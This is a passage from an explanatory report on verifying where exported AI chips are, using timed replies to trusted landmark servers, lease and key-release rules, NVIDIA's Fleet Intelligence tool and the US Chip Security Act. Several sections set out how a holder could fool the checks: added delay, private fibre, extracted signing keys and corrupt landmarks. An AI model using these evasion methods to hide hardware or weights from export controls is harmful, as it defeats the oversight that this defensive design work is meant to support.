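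A limit based on the speed of light in fibre would allow a longer delay, just under 20 milliseconds. But a holder in Hainan might have a faster link. Radio waves travel through air at almost the full speed of light, which is why trading firms use chains of microwave towers between Chicago and New York. Laser links between satellites have the same advantage. Only the 13-millisecond limit holds whatever equipment the holder uses.

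That strict limit causes trouble for honest customers, because their signals travel through optical fibre and rarely take a straight route. IAPS cites a packet from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km to cover about 7,500 km. In the time light in a vacuum needs to reach forbidden territory and return, a signal in fibre covers only two-thirds of that distance. The table shows how far away an honest server can be, measured along the cable and ignoring delays in network equipment.

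| Landmark | Nearest territory to exclude | Limit at light speed | Longest cable an honest server can have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, 1,975 km | 13.2 ms | About 1,300 km |
| Osaka | Eastern end of Jilin province, China, 960 km | 6.4 ms | 640 km |
| Seoul | North Korea, about 40 km | 0.27 ms | 27 km |

A server in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, should pass easily. One in Bangkok, more than 1,400 km away, could not respond to the Singapore landmark in time and would need a closer landmark.

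In an IAPS example with real timings, a landmark in Osaka checks a chip in central Tokyo and measures an average one-way delay of 4.665 milliseconds. At fibre speed, that delay puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, which narrowly excludes China. If the owner had resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the delay would be 24.24 milliseconds and the bound 4,848 km, which would not rule out China. IAPS acknowledges that the 933 km circle includes part of North Korea, but thinks it extremely unlikely that a chip there could answer Osaka so quickly.

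At light speed, the Tokyo chip's bound grows to 1,400 km. Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka, so a server that really is in Tokyo now fails the check. After some experiments with real delays, IAPS suspected that the light-speed limit would often reject chips that are where their owners say they are, perhaps more than half the time.

The obvious solution is a landmark in Tokyo. IAPS estimates that covering the world would take several dozen landmarks at most. A few per continent would be enough in most regions, but parts of East Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each large city. Each server would cost roughly $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the top of both ranges, 36 landmarks would cost $810,000 over three years, which is consistent with IAPS's estimate of less than $1 million for several years.

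### What the holder can fake

The holder can easily add delay by storing each message for a while or sending it by a long route. This only enlarges the circle in which the chip might be, and with a fixed limit, a larger circle means a failed check.

Adding delay helps a holder more when the checking system estimates the chip's location than when it only sets a maximum distance. IAPS cites a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which attackers used added delay to shift a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. A developer who wants to exclude one country should therefore use a maximum distance and treat the chip's location as unproven whenever a reply is slow.

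The holder can also reduce delay, but only the part caused by congestion and detours. Telecom companies rent out unused cable, called dark fibre, for private traffic. IAPS estimates that a strand from Kaliningrad, in Russia, to Gdańsk, in Poland, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. If a landmark's limit relied on ordinary internet traffic being slow, this line could make a chip in Kaliningrad appear to be in Poland. No line can beat a limit based on the speed of light, but the two cities are so close that the limit would have to be less than a millisecond.

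A relay doesn't help the holder. Suppose the server is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, and the holder rents a computer in Singapore to answer for it. The rented computer can't sign the nonce, so it has to forward it to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which takes at least 17 milliseconds. A virtual private network, which makes traffic appear to come from another country, fails for the same reason.

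If the holder extracts the signing key, the rented computer can sign the nonce itself and reply in well under a millisecond. The check locates the key, so it locates the chip only as long as the key can't leave the chip. An attacker could have used the key that forged attestations in the TEE.fail attack to fake a location in the same way.

The holder could also leave a second genuine server in Singapore to answer for the one in Shenzhen. Its signature would be valid but made with a different key. The broker must therefore renew the lease only for the machine whose own key signed the reply to the landmark, so it has to be able to recognise individual chips.

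A later implementation outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes a related weakness inside the server. Most GPUs can't communicate directly with a landmark, so the server's main processor relays the messages. The processor should only relay what the GPU has signed. If it can copy the GPU's credentials or use them remotely, so can anyone who controls it.

Finally, the holder can attack the landmark. IAPS cites a 2021 study by Jiang and colleagues in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a machine's estimated position by about 700 km. A distance cap is more fragile if it relies on one landmark, because a single corrupt landmark can report a quick reply that never happened. The developer can require confirmation from two landmarks with different owners, or run the timing program in an attested environment, as the later outline suggests. A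 landmark in the suspect country would give more precise results, but it would be the easiest for that country's government to take over.

### Recognising a GPU without its key

Because the location check depends on the key, researchers have looked for ways to recognise a chip by its physical differences. Small variations in manufacturing make some of a GPU's processing units slightly faster than others, and the pattern differs even between GPUs of the same model. Fingerprinting software times the units on a set of tasks and compares the pattern with an earlier recording.

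In 2022 researchers from Israel, France and Australia showed that a web page could use a technique called DrawnApart to tell apart visitors' computers with the same hardware and software by testing their graphics chips. In a test on about 2,550 devices, the technique increased the median time for which a tracking program could follow a device by up to 67 per cent.

A developer could use such a fingerprint to notice that two GPUs were using one identity. But variation in network delays hides the tiny differences between GPUs from the landmark, so software on the server has to take the measurements. A holder who has the GPU's key and controls that software could submit an old recording. Fingerprints are more useful to an inspector who runs the test on site. Heat, age and driver updates may also change a GPU's fingerprint. DrawnApart's results are for consumer graphics chips and don't show how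 well fingerprinting would work on the thousands of near-identical GPUs in a data centre.

### Tests of accuracy and false alarms

Most published tests have tried to locate a machine, which is harder than showing that it isn't in China. The later outline, which draws on interviews with seven university researchers, summarizes several results. Kohls and Diaz located machines in Europe to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 nodes. Sheng and colleagues achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. IAPS cites work with a median error below 10 km where landmarks were plentiful and well placed.

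Before checking a location, the landmarks in these systems time messages among themselves and draw a curve relating delay to distance, rather than using the speed of light alone. In Sheng and colleagues' method, about 95 per cent of the measured pairs fall below the curve, which then gives the maximum distance assumed for each delay. A landmark typically times 20 replies and keeps the fastest, because congestion has delayed it least.

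The curve gives tighter results than the light-speed limit and fails fewer honest machines than a limit that ignores how the internet is built. But it describes ordinary connections, so a holder with a private line can beat it, though not the light-speed limit. The tests didn't include AI chips or machines whose owners were trying to hide them on private lines.

Regional networks can also distort the results. IAPS found that a message took about 356 milliseconds to go from Seoul to Shanghai and back, slightly longer than a round trip to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. Light could travel 53,000 km and back in that time, which is more than the circumference of the Earth, so the measurement can't rule out any location on Earth.

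The outline recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only when suspicious readings persist, to avoid false accusations. It also suggests tracing the route that messages take and asking internet providers about their networks. Customs investigators can wait for repeated measurements, but the delay gives a diverted server several more days of use if nothing else stops it.

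### What silence means

Signal delay gives no information about the location of a chip that doesn't answer the landmark. The chip may be in a warehouse, on a ship, under repair or behind a broken connection. It may also be running a stolen model offline in a forbidden country.

A server's silence is weak evidence of theft or diversion at first because ordinary faults are much more common. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 servers, of which 200 are silent for ordinary reasons and 5 because someone has diverted them. The chance that a silent server has been diverted is then about 2 per cent. After a month, repairs and deliveries may have brought all but 20 of the 200 back, which raises the chance to 20 per cent. If the owner has also accounted for 15 of those 20, half of the 10 servers still unexplained are diverted.

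This is why the implementation outline calls for owners to report events such as the resale or retirement of a chip. A registry that lists each chip's owner and expected location serves the same purpose. Neither replaces an inspection, since a customer who has smuggled a server can report it as scrapped.

Even a perfect alarm wouldn't stop the model on a server that a thief has taken while it was running.

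### Making the lease depend on location

The developer can enforce the location check by refusing to renew a lease or release a key until a landmark has recently received a fast enough reply from the server. A server that doesn't reply or is in the wrong place then gets no renewal or key, so the developer doesn't have to decide whether a missing reply means theft.

Chip makers don't have to add anything to support these location checks. The measured software can create a temporary key, tie it to its attestation report as it does for a key release, and use it to answer the landmarks. Whoever holds the accelerator can delay the replies but can't take the key elsewhere.

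The table shows what happens to a smuggled server under both arrangements. The server has a 24-hour lease, which it renews every 8 hours. The delay limit for the Singapore landmark is 13 milliseconds.

| Time | What happens | If the check only raises an alarm | If the key and lease depend on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 6 a.m. | The server, in Singapore, replies in 2 ms | The developer knows it is within 300 km | The lease runs until 6 a.m. on Tuesday |
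| Monday, 7 a.m. | The smuggler unplugs the network but leaves the power on | The model runs | The model runs |
| Monday, 2 p.m. | The server misses its next check | The developer sees that it is silent | The developer sees the same, and the server gets no renewal |
| Tuesday, 6 a.m. | 24 hours have passed | The model runs | The software erases the key and the weights |
| Wednesday | The smuggler switches the server off and ships it | The power cut erases the key | Nothing remains to erase |
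| Ten days later | The server connects from Shenzhen and asks for the key, and its fastest reply takes 45 ms | The developer gets another alarm, but the broker releases the key | The broker refuses |

With alarms alone, the smuggler can disconnect the server again as soon as the server has the key, then run the model in Shenzhen until the next power cut. The combined rule limits the smuggler to 23 hours of use in Singapore and none in Shenzhen. A server that replies in 45 milliseconds could be up to 6,750 km away, so the reply doesn't prove that the server is in China. The broker doesn't need that proof, because the customer has to show that the server is somewhere permitted.

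The location rule has to apply to both the key release and the renewals. If it applied only to renewals, the server in Shenzhen would receive a new key with a 24-hour lease each time it restarted.

The last row doesn't apply to a self-unlocking server. Such a server doesn't request a key from the broker, so only its stored expiry date can stop it.

Under the combined rule, any false alarm could cause a loss of service. If a ship's anchor cuts an undersea cable and traffic takes a longer route, an honest server's replies may slow down for weeks. But the server needs only one fast reply to pass the check, so it can keep trying. The extra attempts don't help a smuggler, because nobody can produce a fast reply from too far away without the key.

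Suppose only one attempt in ten is fast enough, and the server tries every 10 minutes during the 16 hours or more between its first missed renewal and the end of its lease. If the attempts were independent, all 96 would fail about once in 25,000 times. They aren't fully independent, and a server whose cable route is too long will fail every time. The developer should check for this during installation and, if needed, add a closer landmark before relying on the rule.

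### Places where the check doesn't help

The check works only over a live two-way connection. An administrator at a disconnected site can carry in an ordinary renewal on a memory stick, but a reply that takes a day could have come from anywhere on Earth. A one-way link doesn't work either, so classified sites and some sovereign ones can't use the check.

A thief who stays inside the permitted area also passes the check. With the 13-millisecond limit, a server stolen in Singapore could be running in Johor or on the Indonesian island of Batam. A developer can shrink the area by lowering the limit, and a landmark in the same building would work much like the site servers that hold part of a key. These checks don't stop an occupier, because the hardware at a captured site hasn't moved.

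The check also gives no information about the people using the server. Someone in a forbidden country can send prompts to a machine in Malaysia without moving any hardware. American officials have begun to treat this as a separate problem. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), new Commerce Department rules on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November 2026.

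### Evidence that chips go missing

The United States bars companies from selling advanced AI chips to Chinese customers without a licence, which gives smugglers a reason to buy them elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that authorities believe billions of dollars' worth have reached Chinese buyers through intermediaries. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and found $13.4 million worth of NVIDIA GPUs moving through regional trade routes, some through shell companies and research projects.

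C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected diversion. That figure is the value of the purchases, not an estimate of what reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, in which the chips pass to "our customers' customers' customer". He said NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but had stopped selling to it after some inspections were obstructed. The Justice Department is also investigating.

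Only weeks earlier, Huang had said that NVIDIA had counted all its GPUs at Megaspeed. A count is good evidence only for the day of the visit and the rooms inspectors enter. A timed reply from each chip would be cheaper to repeat, and if an owner blocked the replies, their absence would be recorded.

These cases show that buyers will hide where a server is going, though none of the reports describes a smuggled server with a developer's encrypted model on it.

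### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already gives customers location data for their GPUs through a free monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence. According to TecnoAndroid, the customer installs an open-source program on each server, which reads data about the GPUs and sends it to an NVIDIA cloud service. NVIDIA introduced the tool in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. It works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but only Blackwell and Vera Rubin add a cryptographic check that the chips are genuine.

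EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the tool as combining information reported by the servers with communication delays to judge whether GPUs are at authorised sites. NVIDIA has not published its distance limits or explained how it would verify a location during an audit, so outsiders can't tell how well the method would withstand a holder determined to evade it.

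The program was voluntary at first. Then, according to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol if they wanted to be official partners, which get preferred access to chips. Even then, NVIDIA didn't automatically receive location data from every customer.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA went further and said that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the aim as combating "the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the rule applies to some overseas providers, who would use the tool to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery.

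NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, equivalent to about 1,400 racks of 72. This is a small share of the millions it has sold, and the total doesn't show how many are in places where smuggling is likely. NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty.

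Fleet Intelligence resembles the case in the middle column of the smuggled server's timeline. Its program only reads data, so the service can show that a server has moved or stopped reporting, but it can't stop a model from running there. The customer installs the program, and a thief can remove it. If the customer agreed to share the data, a model developer could still use it, for example by refusing renewals to any server that has stopped reporting.

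### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records that a House committee approved a revised version by 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that it would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the money.

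The bill's supporters then attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The Korea Times reported in November that the Senate's version already included it (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed had agreed to keep it in the final package. Congress had not yet passed that package, and people familiar with the talks said the bill had changed only slightly.

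The wording has become less specific about location. In August 2025 a draft on the website of the House Rules Committee (2025) required each exported chip to have a security mechanism "that permits location verification". *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the House defence bill in June 2026, instead requires a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Timed replies to a trusted landmark would meet this requirement, but so would regular on-site audits or statements from an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips.

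Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would have 210 days from enactment to recommend mechanisms, 270 days to propose rules and a year to make them final. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the final rules would be due at the end of 2027. If a company could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be, the rules could require it to report and explain the failure after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, but the chip would keep working.

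The most sensitive part of the debate has been whether the government could order chips switched off. Huizenga's text states that nothing in it directs the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or to mandate a location mechanism that needs hardware changes. The clause doesn't forbid companies to build an off switch. A developer could also make its own model's lease depend on location, since the GPU would still run everything else.

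The bill does not apply to chips in the United States or to chips designed for uses outside data centres, so it would not help a developer whose server disappears from a building in Texas.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A former congressman quotes this in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column against adding chip controls to the defence bill. He compares the proposed controls with the satellite export rules he voted for in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts, and the American industry lost business.

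He fears that customers will turn to Chinese chips in the same way. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, he writes, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But those figures are for sales inside China, where American export limits already shut out the best American chips, so they are poor evidence of how buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf would react to a location check.

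The claim that tracking may be infeasible is now hard to defend. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November that NVIDIA had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible. Eighteen days later, NVIDIA announced its own requirement for overseas cloud companies.

The association's objection that the mechanisms are untested is stronger. Nobody has published a trial in which AI chips responded to landmarks while a well-funded team tried to fool the check, and IAPS expects that a government willing to be caught could defeat it at least some of the time. IAPS argues that an imperfect check is still worthwhile, like a spam filter, because it catches careless smugglers and raises costs for the rest.

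Location checks could also make chips easier to export. IAPS suggests that governments might have less need for bans covering whole countries if exporters could show where chips are. Following the same reasoning, Huizenga's text calls for the Commerce Department to consider more flexible export rules for chips with these mechanisms. A foreign customer might accept a check in which the chip replies only with a signed nonce if this allowed the customer to buy better hardware.
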